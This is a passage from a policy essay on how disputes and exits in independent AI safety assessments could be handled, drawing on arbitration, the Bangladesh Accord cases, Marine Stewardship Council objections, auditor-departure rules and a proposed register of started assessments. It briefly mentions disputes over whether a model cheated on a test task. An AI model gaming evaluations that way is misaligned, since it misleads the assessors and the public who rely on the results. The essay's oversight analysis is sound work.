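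An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' consent. A company that has only made a public pledge has not agreed to arbitrate with anyone, so the commitment needs an arbitration clause, and someone entitled to use it, before a dispute arises.

### Which disputes suit which process

In expert determination, the two sides ask a specialist to answer one defined technical question and agree to accept the answer. Buyers and sellers of companies often use an accountant this way to settle the final price. The expert can investigate for herself and doesn't have to choose between two sets of arguments. But the New York Convention doesn't cover her decision, so if the loser ignores it, the winner has to sue for breach of contract.

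A mediator decides nothing. He helps the two sides find a settlement, and either can walk away.

| Dispute | Suitable process | Question to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The company cancelled access | Arbitration | Did the contract promise this access, and did the company have a permitted reason to withdraw it? |
| The model or the report was late | Arbitration | Who missed which date, and how many extra days does the other side get? |
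| The company wants to remove a passage | Arbitration, by someone cleared to read it | Does the passage fall into a category of secret that both sides agreed to protect? |
| The sides disagree about whether the model cheated on a task | Expert determination | Does the record of the attempt meet the definition they accepted before testing? |
| The sides need a new timetable | Mediation | Which dates could both accept? |
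| The sides disagree about whether the model is safe | None of these | |

Arbitrators are good at deciding whether someone did what a text required, but no agreed text defines a safe model. In a dispute over METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, an arbitrator could have ruled that a contract required METR to count cheating as failure, which would have made 11 hours the official figure. She could not have said whether that figure accurately measured what the model could do. An award on safety would also bind only the company and the assessor. The company would surely quote a win in its advertising, though the people at risk from a wrong decision would have had no part in the case.

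A company can let an arbitrator decide part of the safety question by promising something specific, such as extra safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a named test. The arbitrator can then rule on whether the company kept the promise, but not on whether the level was sensible.

Expert determination could examine the technical questions in more depth, but many of the world's few hundred specialists work, or hope to work, for an AI company or an assessor.

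Mediation has a different weakness. A company and an assessor who mediate over a harsh finding may both be happy with softer wording, since the company avoids a headline and the assessor keeps a client. Outsiders are then worse off without knowing it. Mediation therefore suits disputes about dates and practical arrangements better than disputes about conclusions, and any change it produces in a report belongs in the log of the company's comments.

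### The Bangladesh Accord

A well-known test of arbitration in a voluntary safety scheme comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013, a building housing garment factories in Bangladesh, Rana Plaza, collapsed and killed more than 1,000 workers. Forty brands and retailers then signed an agreement with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and eight Bangladeshi unions, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed. Companies joined voluntarily but were bound by the agreement once they signed.

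Under the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), an independent inspector examined the factories and published reports. Each brand had to make its suppliers repair dangerous buildings by fixed dates, and had to negotiate prices that made the repairs affordable.

Under clause 5, disputes went first to a steering committee with three seats for the unions, three for the companies and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. The committee had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then appeal to "a final and binding arbitration process", and the winner could enforce the award in the courts of the loser's home country.

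This clause was stronger than anything in the current AI commitments, but badly drafted. It specified no city, institution or number of arbitrators. It made the UNCITRAL Model Law govern the process, but the Model Law is a United Nations template for national legislation, not a set of rules for running a case. On the day the two union federations signed, a writer on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog (2013) applauded the brands' commitment but thought the clause needed "a quick review by a lawyer with international arbitration experience".

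#### The unions' two cases

In 2016 the unions accused two brands of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to make the repairs affordable. The steering committee appointed one investigator from each side. In one of the cases both investigators agreed that the brand had no systematic way of managing its duties until early 2016. The committee still deadlocked in that case, with all three union members finding merit in the charge and all three company members finding none. It also deadlocked over the other brand.

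The unions began arbitration against the first brand on 8 July 2016 and against the second on 11 October. The brands replied that a deadlock was not a "decision", so the unions had nothing to appeal. They also argued that the flaws in clause 5 might make it unworkable, but agreed to arbitrate these two disputes under United Nations rules. If they had refused, the unions might have had to spend months in court proving that the clause worked.

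The unions chose one arbitrator, and the two brands chose another. The two sides couldn't agree on a president, so the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, an intergovernmental body that administers such cases, appointed one in February 2017. The court then asked for an initial deposit of €150,000 per case, half from each side. Because the unions were in both cases, they had to deposit €150,000 before paying their own lawyers, while each brand had to deposit €75,000, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Termination Order* (2018).

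In September 2017, nearly 14 months after the first claim, the tribunal ruled that it could hear both cases. It reasoned in *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) that clause 5 did not specify what a decision had to look like, and that the 21-day limit was too short for an elaborate one. The tribunal found it enough that the committee had investigated, discussed the charges and recorded that it could not agree.

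The tribunal then ordered both sides to produce documents. On 23 November 2017, the day after a further order about those documents, the unions and the first brand asked it to suspend their case, and they settled on 15 December. The second brand settled on 18 January 2018, two months before the hearing. The timing suggests that having to hand over internal documents helped persuade the brands to settle, though the published orders don't prove it.

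The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* reported that one of the two brands had agreed to pay $2.3 million. By the time the tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, the brands had met all their terms, including paying more than $2.3 million for repairs, according to IndustriALL (2018). The unions had also asked for extra pay for workers in hazardous buildings and a declaration that the brands had broken the agreement, but the tribunal never ruled on the charges and so made no declaration. More than 200 other signatories still didn't know how far a brand had to go to make repairs "financially feasible".

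The cases still support the use of arbitration. Unions that had failed to win a vote obtained money for factory repairs from companies that strongly denied breaking the agreement. A committee with equal numbers on each side could not have forced that result, and a committee of the brands' own directors would probably not have tried.

#### What the later agreements kept

The unions and brands fixed the arbitration clause when they renewed the agreement. The *2018 Accord* (2018) placed any arbitration in The Hague under the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which prevented another argument about where to hold it. By 2021 the procedure also included an investigation by the agreement's own staff and a chance to mediate, according to the law firm Pogust Goodhead (2021).

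The current agreement, the International Accord (2023), keeps all this but replaces the three arbitrators with one, whom the parties choose jointly. It also adopts arbitration rules designed for international labour agreements. The agreement no longer contains the 21-day limit and leaves timing to a separate procedure. The arbitration clause still refers to an appeal against the committee's "decision", so it does not specify what happens after a tie. Drafters of an AI commitment could avoid the argument by writing that either side may go to arbitration if the committee has not decided within 21 days.

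The settlements worried some companies' lawyers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills warned brands to note the "potentially far-reaching impact" of signing, according to The Fashion Law's *As Brands Adopt New Bangladesh Accord*. But 199 brands and retailers were signatories in October 2023, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord*, not far below the 2015 peak. The threat of arbitration evidently did not drive most brands away. Its effect on AI companies is harder to predict, because the brands signed under heavy public pressure after a disaster that had killed more than 1,000 people.

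### Letting outsiders object: the Marine Stewardship Council

A dispute between a company and its assessor reaches an arbitrator only if one of them complains, and neither has a reason to complain about an assessment that is too generous. The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), which runs the blue label for sustainable seafood, lets third parties complain.

A certifier scores a fishery on 28 indicators, and the fishery needs at least 60 on each. After the certifier publishes its final draft report, anyone with a recognised interest has 15 working days to object, according to MSC. For many years an independent lawyer adjudicated these objections. In the process described in MSC's *At least one notice of objection has been received* (2024), the adjudicator decides whether the objection has a reasonable chance of success and encourages the objector, the fishery and the certifier to settle. The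 certifier has to answer the objection in detail and say whether it will change its report. If the talks fail, the adjudicator holds a hearing and can dismiss the objection, or uphold it and send the assessment back.

The best-known study of this procedure is *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications*, by Christian, Ainley and colleagues (2013). They examined 19 objections, which covered 12% of certified fisheries but 35% of certified seafood by weight, so objectors had targeted the larger fisheries. Only one objection stopped a certification. WholeFoods Magazine reported that it was against a Faroese mackerel fishery. Christian and colleagues concluded that the MSC's standard was too lenient and gave certifiers and adjudicators too much room for generous interpretation. Some of the team worked for conservation groups that campaign on fishing, including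 Greenpeace.

One success in 19 doesn't show by itself that the adjudicators were too soft. They would also have rejected most objections if the certifiers had usually been right or the objectors had brought weak cases. The count also leaves out objections that improved a certificate without blocking it. The conservation charity WWF and another group, APA, objected to certifying a Russian pollock fishery. WWF withdrew its objection after the fishery changed its data collection plans. The adjudicator made the certifier do more work on APA's objection, and the fishery got a stronger action plan, according to MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues final decision in Russia Sea of Okhotsk pollock fishery*. The MSC has an obvious interest in describing the outcome this way.

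The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis* (2010) identified a limit of the procedure. The adjudicator judged only whether the certifier had done its job properly, not whether the fishery was sustainable. A dubious but defensible score would therefore stand if the certifier had followed every step. Objecting was also expensive, with a maximum fee of £15,000 until the MSC cut it to £5,000 in August 2010.

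An adjudicator who reviews only the certifier's work can still catch a serious mistake. In January 2021 an adjudicator upheld an objection to certifying an Australian orange roughy fishery and told the certifier to reconsider how national law classified the species, according to MSC's *Independent adjudicator issues decision on objections* (2021). The certifier remained responsible for the conclusion. By July 2024 an Australian orange roughy fishery was again being considered for certification and had drawn another objection.

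The MSC has kept adjusting the procedure. It announced a pilot, begun in February 2025, that allowed panels of up to three adjudicators for complex cases and charged a fee for objections accepted for review. The MSC's *Objections process changes* describes another reform, which passes objections to Assurance Services International, the body that accredits the certifiers, and limits them more tightly to the certifier's performance. An accreditor knows certifiers' work well, but upholding an objection may mean admitting that it has been supervising a poor certifier.

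An AI version would be useful against lenient assessors. A qualified outsider could check whether an assessor had tested the version it named, followed its stated method and given evidence for each conclusion, without having to decide whether the model was safe. But the objector would need to see enough of the report to criticise it, which heavy redaction would make difficult.

### A standing offer that almost nobody has used

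The data transfer frameworks between the European Union and the United States show how a company can agree in advance to arbitrate with people it doesn't know. European law restricts sending personal data to countries that protect it less well. The Privacy Shield, which ran from 2016 until the EU's top court struck it down in 2020, and the Data Privacy Framework, which replaced it in 2023, let American companies receive this data if they publicly promise to follow a set of privacy principles. Joining is voluntary, but a company that joins also agrees to arbitrate with any European whose complaint about a broken promise remains unresolved.

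Some of the terms help the person complaining. Arbitrators come from an approved list, the case should finish within 90 days, and a fund that the companies pay into covers the arbitrators' fees. But the person must first complain to the company, then to an independent complaints body, and then through a data protection authority to the US Department of Commerce. An arbitrator can then order the company to show, correct, delete or return the data, but can't award damages.

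Europeans have barely used the option, and no award under either framework is publicly known. Some complaints were probably resolved satisfactorily at an earlier stage, so low use does not prove whether companies kept their promises. Few people would also hire a lawyer and go through three other procedures to get a record deleted. The unions in Bangladesh, by contrast, had staff, money and a large law firm, and they were asking for millions of dollars.

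The standing offer is the useful part for AI. Each signatory to the White House accord could declare that it will arbitrate with any assessor it hires, and perhaps with a few named organisations, over whether it has kept the accord. An offer open to the public would probably go unused unless someone had both the money and a reason to accept it.

### How quickly a tribunal can rule

Critics call arbitration slow, and the Bangladesh cases support them. The first took 17 months to settle and the second 15, and neither reached a hearing. In that time, an AI developer would have replaced the disputed model several times. But the parties choose most of the timetable, and other tribunals work much faster.

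| Process | What it decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), expedited | The whole dispute | Six months from the first case conference |
| ICC, highly expedited | The whole dispute | Three months from the first case conference |
| EU–US data transfer frameworks | An individual's remaining privacy complaint | 90 days from notice |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | Temporary measures | 15 days after the arbitrator receives the file |
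| Court of Arbitration for Sport, at the Olympics | An urgent sporting dispute | 24 hours from the application |

The ICC runs one of the main international arbitration services. Its *2026 Arbitration Rules 2014 Mediation Rules* (2026) include a highly expedited track, which came into force on 1 June 2026 and applies only if both sides agree, whatever the amount in dispute. One arbitrator decides the case and may do so without a hearing.

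In the earlier example, a company delivers its model on 1 March, the report is due on 29 March and the launch is planned for 1 April. Suppose that on 10 March the company withdraws the version without safeguards. If the assessor starts a highly expedited case that day, the company has 30 days to answer, the arbitrator has another week to hold a first conference, and the award is due three months after that, around 16 July. If the launch went ahead as planned, the model would have been on sale for 15 weeks by then.

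An emergency arbitrator would be quicker but still too slow. Under the *2026 Arbitration Rules* (2026), the ICC normally appoints one within two days, and the arbitrator has 15 days to issue an order. The assessor could get its access back on 27 March, two days before its report is due. It would also have to pay $50,000 up front and would normally have to file a full arbitration claim within ten days of applying.

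The emergency rules let a party seek almost immediate protection by asking, without the other side's knowledge, for a preliminary order that forbids the other side to frustrate the purpose of the application. An assessor could use such an order to stop a company deleting the withdrawn version or the record of who cancelled the login. The arbitrator must then hear the company promptly and may change the order.

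The Court of Arbitration for Sport settles Olympic disputes fast enough for an AI launch. It has sent a temporary tribunal to the Games since 1996, with arbitrators already in the host city. Its rules call for a decision within 24 hours, though its president can extend the time in exceptional cases. Athletes accept its authority in their entry forms and pay no fee. Nobody has to spend weeks finding an arbitrator or arguing about consent, the steps that held up the Bangladesh cases.

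The Court of Arbitration for Sport can rule quickly partly because it answers narrow questions. In February 2022, one of its panels took only a few days to let the Russian skater Kamila Valieva compete after a failed drug test. The panel ruled only on whether a provisional suspension should keep her out of the event. Another panel decided the doping charge itself and banned her in January 2024.

An AI scheme could divide its disputes in the same way. Within three days, a standby arbitrator could decide whether a company must restore access for now and could extend the report date by the days lost. A slower case would decide whether there was a breach. In the example, the assessor would have its access back by 13 March. The arbitrators would need to sign secrecy agreements and pass any security checks before a dispute began, since doing this afterwards could take longer than the ruling.

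Some access disputes would take more than three days to decide. An arbitrator can tell quickly from a contract and a log that the company cancelled a promised login. But if the company replies that it has discovered a security threat, the evidence may be sensitive and slow to understand, as the logs of the Hugging Face attack were. In that case, the arbitrator might order supervised access on the company's premises as a temporary compromise and examine the security claim later.

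### What exists for AI

Independent dispute resolution for AI assessments is mostly still a proposal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that disputes between a company and its auditor go to an escalation process, such as arbitration, that doesn't significantly delay the audit. They also want standard terms of engagement, partly to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor. Those terms would be a good place for an arbitration clause, because an assessor that depends on a company for access would struggle to demand one on its own.

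They also propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with power to revoke accreditation. That body could punish an assessor for poor work, but it could not make a company restore a login unless the company had agreed to obey it. The two ideas address different failures, and a scheme could use both.

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published don't show whether an assessor could take the company to arbitration. *AI Sandbox* (Waseem, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes a different kind of arrangement, a Finnish project's prototype of a shared platform on which companies and universities test AI together. None of its members is assessing another's claims for the public. Its governance framework has sections on neutrality, roles, access, data, intellectual property, security and exit, but none devoted to disputes. The platform does keep a log of administrative actions and service use, which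 an arbitrator would want when deciding who cut off whom.

### Terms for an AI arbitration clause

#### Who may bring a case

Both the company and the assessor should be able to send a dispute to an independent decision-maker. A company may have a fair complaint too, for instance that the assessor disclosed a secret or refused to correct a figure that the records disprove.

Opening the clause to others is harder. BCLP's *The Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration*, a law firm's commentary on a set of rules for such cases, notes that big companies have little reason to accept a process that exposes them to more claims. The Bangladesh unions avoided this problem by being parties to the agreement from the start. In AI, a consumer group or an association of business customers could sign the public commitment alongside the companies and get a limited right to complain, perhaps only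 about missed dates and cancelled assessments, which are easy to prove without seeing confidential information.

#### Who appoints the arbitrator

Parties that arbitrate often have an advantage if they help to choose the arbitrators. An arbitrator who hopes for more work may hesitate to rule against a company that appears every year. Alexander Colvin, studying employment cases in the United States, found that workers won less often against employers that arbitrated repeatedly. This pattern does not prove bias, because such employers may also have better lawyers and settle the cases they expect to lose.

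A few large developers would be involved in most AI disputes, so there is a serious risk that arbitrators would favour them to win repeat appointments. A neutral body could appoint the arbitrator in every case, rotating through a list approved by both assessors and companies. This would also save time, since in Bangladesh the two sides took about seven months from the first claim to fill the president's seat. The arbitrators should be lawyers or retired judges with no AI clients, helped by a technical adviser whose advice both sides can see. Publishing each arbitrator's past AI rulings would let outsiders check for bias.

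#### What the public learns

Arbitration is usually private. Under the ICC's rules, arbitrators keep everything about a case confidential unless the parties agree otherwise or the law requires disclosure. In a highly expedited case, the parties can agree that the arbitrator does not have to give reasons.

In Bangladesh the brands asked for complete secrecy, but the tribunal refused, citing the public interest in an agreement that covered more than 1,600 factories and two million workers. It released basic information and redacted versions of its orders but kept the brands' names secret, in part because the agreement protected some information linking brands to factories. The names stayed secret after the settlements, and the court's press release, *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), refers to the brands only as "two global fashion brands".

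That compromise would work badly in AI. Shoppers who read about the Bangladesh cases had more than 200 brands to suspect, but customers who learned that an unnamed signatory of the White House accord had broken it would have only six, five of them innocent. The commitment should require publication of the company's name, the question and the result, and let the arbitrator redact the reasons. It should also cover settlements. Otherwise a company that expects to lose could settle the day before the ruling, possibly by offering the assessor better access next year, and keep the dispute secret.

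#### Who pays

An assessor funded by donations can't easily raise $50,000 for an emergency application, let alone the €150,000 that the Bangladesh unions deposited. The cost of a full case may deter it even when it is right. Companies could pay into a fund in advance, as they do under the data transfer frameworks, and the fund would pay the arbitrator whoever brought the case. To discourage weak claims, the arbitrator could make a party that had abused the process repay some of that cost. The unions and the first brand split the tribunal's costs equally when they settled, which is simple but harder on the side with less money.

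#### What the arbitrator can order

Money is a poor remedy for an assessor that has lost two weeks of testing, because its financial loss is small and the public bears most of the harm. The arbitrator should be able to restore access, extend a deadline, permit publication of a passage, require a correction or declare that the company broke its commitment. Even a declaration gives customers and regulators an official finding to act on, which the Bangladesh unions never got.

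An arbitrator should be able to delay a launch only if the company promised to wait for the assessment. Otherwise a temporary order, made in three days on partial evidence, could cost the developer far more than the dispute was worth, and an assessor could threaten to seek one to win some other argument. The arbitrator should not be able to rewrite the assessor's conclusion. She can order the assessor to correct a false statement of fact or follow the scoring rule it accepted, then leave it to draw its own conclusion from the corrected evidence.

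#### Getting the order obeyed

Courts can enforce an arbitrator's final award against a company that ignores it. Courts in some countries will also enforce an emergency arbitrator's temporary order, but courts in others will not. Even a court that will enforce the order may take weeks, by which time the company has released the model and access is of little use.

The clause should therefore include a consequence that doesn't need a court. For example, if the company has not restored access within two days of an order, the assessor could stop work, issue a disclaimer and publish the order with it. The company could still refuse to comply, but its refusal would become public. It could not treat publication as a breach of confidentiality, because it would have agreed to this in advance.

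## Making disagreements public

An arbitrator can rule only if the company or the assessor starts a case, and an assessor that hopes to work for the company again may prefer to leave quietly. Company law already requires that when a financial auditor stops working for a client, one or both of them must tell the public. In some cases they must also disclose whether they disagreed, but nobody has to decide who was right.

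### When an American company's auditor leaves

If the auditor of a listed American company resigns on a Monday, the company has four business days, until Friday, to report the change to the SEC on Form 8-K, which companies use for urgent news. Item 4.01 of the form covers auditor changes, and Item 304 of Regulation S-K lists what the company must disclose. The law firm Cooley, in *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, warns that there are no exceptions, so the company can't save the news for an annual report due later that week. Another law firm, Sidley, infers from the rules on departing directors that the four days start when the company receives notice, even if the notice is unwritten.

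When a company's auditor leaves, the company must state whether the auditor resigned, declined to stand again or was dismissed, according to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual*. It must give the date and say whether the board or one of its committees approved the decision. It must also disclose whether, in the last two years, the auditor qualified or disclaimed its opinion or declared the accounts wrong. Certain warnings must be reported too, such as that the auditor could no longer rely on what managers told it.

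The company must also describe any disagreements with the auditor from its last two financial years, or the months since, that were serious enough for the auditor to have mentioned in its report if they had not been resolved. This includes disagreements that were resolved, so the company can't avoid disclosure by giving way shortly before the auditor leaves. The regulation excludes differences that arose from incomplete facts and ended when the auditor got the missing information, such as when an auditor questions a payment and then sees the invoice.

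The company must also ask its former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account, and file the letter with the form. If the auditor refuses to write one, SEC staff expect the company to disclose the refusal. If the company files nothing at all, the auditor must notify the SEC directly. An SEC official explained in 1988 that an auditor could do this and still protect the client's secrets by stating only that it had stopped working for the company by a certain date, or that it had sent its letter.

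A company might also change auditors to find one that will accept accounts the old one rejected, a practice called opinion shopping. PLI's *The Mysteries of Form 10-K Item 9 and Reporting Auditor Changes*, a guide from a legal training organisation, explains the rule against hiding it. If the new auditor accepts the disputed treatment for similar large transactions that year or the next, the company must describe the old disagreement again and show how the accounts would have looked under the former auditor's method. An AI commitment could adopt the same rule, requiring a company that replaced a harsh assessor with a lenient one to publish the old result beside the new one.

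### Britain has the auditor write the statement

In America the company writes the account of an auditor's departure and the auditor comments on it. In Britain, section 519 of the *Companies Act 2006* requires an auditor that leaves a listed company, bank or insurer, at any time and for any reason, to send the company a statement of its reasons. Auditors of other companies don't have to send one in some routine cases, such as leaving at the end of their term. The statement must include anything about the departure that the auditor thinks shareholders or creditors should know.

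Before 2006, a departing auditor had to make a statement only if it thought there was something relevant to report, according to the official notes to the *Companies Act 2006*. A shareholder who received nothing couldn't easily tell whether the departure was harmless or the auditor was withholding something. The Act originally removed this ambiguity by requiring every departing auditor to make a statement, even if only that there was nothing to report. Parliament relaxed the rule for routine departures in 2015.

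An auditor who resigns sends the statement with the notice of resignation. The company then has 14 days to send copies to everyone entitled to see its accounts, or to ask a court for permission not to. The court can give permission only if the auditor is using the statement to get "needless publicity for defamatory matter", and it can make the auditor pay the company's costs. If the auditor hears of no court application within 21 days, it has seven more days to send a copy to the registrar of companies, whose files anyone can read. A statement dated 1 March should reach the registrar by 28 March.

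The auditor must also send a copy to the audit regulator straight away. If the auditor is leaving before the end of its term, the company usually has 28 days to give the regulator its own account of the reasons or endorse the auditor's. Failing to do any of this is a criminal offence, punishable by a fine.

The British court procedure would be a useful model for AI assessment contracts. OpenAI's published terms require an assessor to get approval before publishing. Under the British rule, publication is the default, and a company that objects has two weeks to ask a court to block it on one narrow ground. An AI version would also need a ground for protecting genuine secrets, and someone who can rule faster than a court.

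### How much investors learn

Companies report a disagreement in only a small share of auditor changes. Serious disagreements may be rare, or both sides may prefer to describe them as discussions. Readers can't tell which from the filings alone, because a company that hides a disagreement gives the same answer as one that never had any. The SEC's list also has no separate item for the reason for the change, so a company with no disagreement to report can drop its auditor without explaining why.

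The SEC made little use of the reports in the early 2000s. *Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003), by the agency's inspector general, reviewed how staff handled them. The SEC's database held about 2,800 records of auditor changes. It showed whether a company had disclosed a disagreement but not the subject, so staff couldn't use it to see which accounting questions were leading to auditors' departures. Staff were supposed to review each report within three business days. In a sample of 142 records, 55 reviews took longer than five days, and those took 17 days on average. One reason was that the reports did not count towards the reviewers' targets.

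Stachnik also compared the reports with the auditors' notices. Of 75 companies on one list of notices, 19 had apparently not filed their own reports. Most were small, with few assets or little trading in their shares. Staff pursued 16 of them without success and closed the files after an average of 82 days. This is weak enforcement, but the SEC could at least use the auditors' notices to identify the missing reports. If only companies had to report, those that stayed silent would have been much harder to catch.

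Researchers compared the share prices of companies that changed auditors after the SEC tightened the rule in 1978 with those of similar companies that did not. Prices seemed to fall around the time of a change, but the results did not support the requirement to describe disagreements. Investors may have learned more from the departure than from the explanation. The evidence is old and comes from stock markets, so it is only a hint for AI, where few people who rely on assessments are trading shares. Still, it suggests that announcing a departure can be useful even when the explanation is poor.

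### What AI assessors disclose under AEF-1

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of assessment organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a disclosure standard for assessors. Its lead author, Conrad Stosz, works at Transluce and chairs the forum, according to NPR. The standard covers who carried out the evaluation, what it examined, how the company limited access and what restricted publication. The company must not have controlled the assessor's organisation or finances, and the assessor must disclose conflicts of interest. The standard ends with a checklist of questions about these conditions, which the assessor can answer and publish with its findings.

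AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, names three assessors, Transluce, METR and SecureBio, as early adopters. An assessor can disclose only what its contract allows, so the letter asks companies to limit their secrecy agreements and to let assessors describe the terms they work under. It would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as security, privacy and trade secrets.

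AEF-1 cannot make up for a secret contract. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies the standard to a range of evaluation projects, but because the contract terms are not public, it has to judge access and independence from outward signs. The paper also cautions that "not documented" means only that nobody reported something. It found its twelve main projects through public documents, so it could not have included a project that ended without leaving any.

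The checklist's wording also leaves gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one question covers only staff who "simultaneously" work for the company or its direct competitors, not those who recently left such a job or hope to get one. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of Anthropic and answered "No" to this question, though one of its evaluators had been discussing a job with Anthropic. The answer was accurate, and METR appears to have disclosed the talks elsewhere in the same report, but a reader who looked only at the checklist would have missed them. Scientific journals commonly ask about a longer period, such as the four years before an article's submission at *PNAS*.

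Ownership by competitors is another gap. In November 2026 OpenAI named the research company Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not rule out the arrangement. Disclosure may be enough here, because there are so few specialists that banning every tie could leave nobody to do the work. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire.

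Longer look-back periods would be easy to add. The harder problem is that the assessor publishes its checklist alongside its findings, so if the company cancels the assessment in its second week and the assessor never publishes, nobody fills in the checklist's line about access limits.

### What outsiders can infer from silence

A company that publishes no outside assessment may never have commissioned one, or may have stopped one that was going badly. Outsiders can draw a useful conclusion from its silence only if they know whether it had started an assessment. The accounting scholar Ronald Dye made the general point in 1985 that a company can withhold bad news with little harm to itself if investors aren't sure it has any news.

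Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Of 100 AI firms, 20 would get a bad result if an outsider assessed them. Forty firms start an assessment. Bad firms are as likely to start as good ones, so eight of the starters are bad and 32 are good. Half the bad starters leave before the report appears, and so do 5% of the good ones, perhaps because of a budget cut. The rest finish and publish.

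| | Bad result | Good result | All firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Start and finish | 4 | 30.4 | 34.4 |
| Start and leave | 4 | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The fractions are averages. If the public learns of every exit, it sees 5.6 firms leave, four of which had bad results. The chance that a firm that left had a bad result is therefore 4 divided by 5.6, or 71%.

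If nobody announces when an assessment starts or stops, outsiders can't distinguish the firms that left from the 60 that never started. They see 65.6 firms with no report, of which 16 are bad, so the chance that any one of them is bad is 24%. They knew that 20% of all firms were bad, so they learn almost nothing from the missing report. A customer could reasonably ignore it, so a firm loses little by leaving.

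The 71% depends on good firms rarely leaving. If a security scare led a quarter of the good starters to pull out, eight good firms would leave along with the four bad ones, and the chance that a firm that left was bad would drop to 33%. Outsiders therefore need to know why a firm left. In practice, they would also need to know what happened in each case, because with only a handful of leading developers they would be judging individual cases rather than averages.

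### A register of started assessments

If the public knows that an assessment started and when the report was due, people can infer from a missing report that the company left, even if the company doesn't admit it. A public register of started assessments would provide both facts.

Similarly, since 2005 leading medical journals have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Outsiders can then look for trials whose results never appeared.

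An AI entry could be very short, listing the company, the assessor, the general subject, the start date and the report's due date. At the end, someone would add whether the assessor had finished, the company had stopped the work or the assessor had resigned. Either side could add a signed comment. In the earlier example, a company delivers its model on 1 March for a report due on 29 March. If it cancelled on 15 March, the two sides would have four business days to record this. If neither did, the entry would show as overdue from 30 March, and a journalist could ask both sides why.

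The two sides should make the entry on the day the company grants access, when neither knows the result. The company gives up little by agreeing then, but would have a strong reason to refuse in the week it received a bad draft. The assessor should be able to update the entry without the company's permission, as the missing filings Stachnik found suggest. The entry should also record the date the work stopped. In a sample of 119 auditors' notices, Stachnik found that 69 carried a different date from the end of the relationship, by about seven days on average, which can be as long as an entire AI assessment.

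OpenAI and Transluce announced their six-week assessment project before it began, so people will notice if no report appears. But METR keeps its tests of unreleased models confidential, so one can end without outsiders knowing.

No existing public list shows which assessments evaluators have begun. California's governor signed a law in September 2026 creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), but the registry will not list the assessments they have begun. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report on outside evaluators' involvement when they release a model, which is too late to reveal an assessment that a company abandoned before deciding what to release. The AI Evaluator Forum could start a register among its members, who already share a standard, but they would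 need their clients to agree to the entries.

A register would not show what an abandoned assessment had found. It could also mislead, because a company might advertise that it was "on the register" as if this meant it had passed. The entry should therefore include a plain statement that the assessor has not yet reached a conclusion.

### What publicity costs

The most serious drawback is that companies may stop volunteering. Suppose a register deters most of the bad firms in the example, so that only four start, along with 36 good ones. If half the bad starters and 5% of the good ones still leave, a firm that leaves now has a 53% chance of a bad result. But the other 16 bad firms are among the 60 that never started, so nobody can see their problems.

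A prior promise reduces this risk. The six signatories of the White House accord have promised to hire auditors, so outsiders would see that a signatory without an entry was behind on its promise. A company that has promised nothing can stay away, and outsiders could not reasonably infer much from its absence.

Engineers who expect every argument with an assessor to become public may also answer only the questions they are asked. The exchanges between METR and Anthropic went well partly because Anthropic could clear up misunderstandings in private. The American exclusion for differences resolved by new facts protects that kind of conversation. A commitment could also limit required disclosure to disagreements the assessor would label "significant" or "critical" on METR's scale.

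The AI Evaluator Forum wants to go further and let assessors describe how their conclusions differ from those of the company's own employees. Readers would learn a lot, since employees often know the system best. But in a small safety team, colleagues could quickly work out who had expressed doubts. An assessor could instead report that some staff disagreed with the company's conclusion and summarise their reasons, after checking with those staff that the summary did not identify anyone.

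Security is a better reason to withhold details of an assessment than to hide that it happened. If an assessor announces that it resigned because a model's safeguards don't work, attackers will try the model right away. ISED recommends giving the public enough detail to understand a result, and giving the developer or a trusted government body the full account of a weakness. The 1988 notice for auditors shows that the public version can contain very little.

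*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) makes a similar case about the secret American framework for reviewing models before release. The government has long published the key lengths that subject encryption products to export controls, while keeping its methods of assessing those products classified. It could likewise publish what triggers an AI review and keep the tests secret. A register could similarly protect launch plans by listing an unreleased model under a number and adding its name on release, or after a year if it is still unreleased.

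Companies can also satisfy a disclosure rule with vague statements such as "The parties have agreed to conclude the engagement", which would be true of almost any exit. A British auditor who writes frankly risks a court application and its costs. The accountants' body ACCA publishes sample statements to help auditors comply, which save time but also make it easier for an unhappy auditor to sound contented. An AI assessor has even more reason to be bland, because it may want access to the next model.

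Fixed questions leave less room for this. An exit notice could include questions about who ended the work, whether the company had withdrawn anything it had promised, whether the assessor had shared a finding the company disputed, and whether the assessor could publish what it had. It is easier to prove that an answer to one of these is false than that a vague statement is misleading. But METR's accurate "No" about simultaneous employment shows that people can answer a fixed question correctly and still leave out what matters. The notice should therefore end with an open question, borrowed from section 519, about whether the people relying on the assessment should know anything else about the departure.

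## Making withdrawal carry a cost

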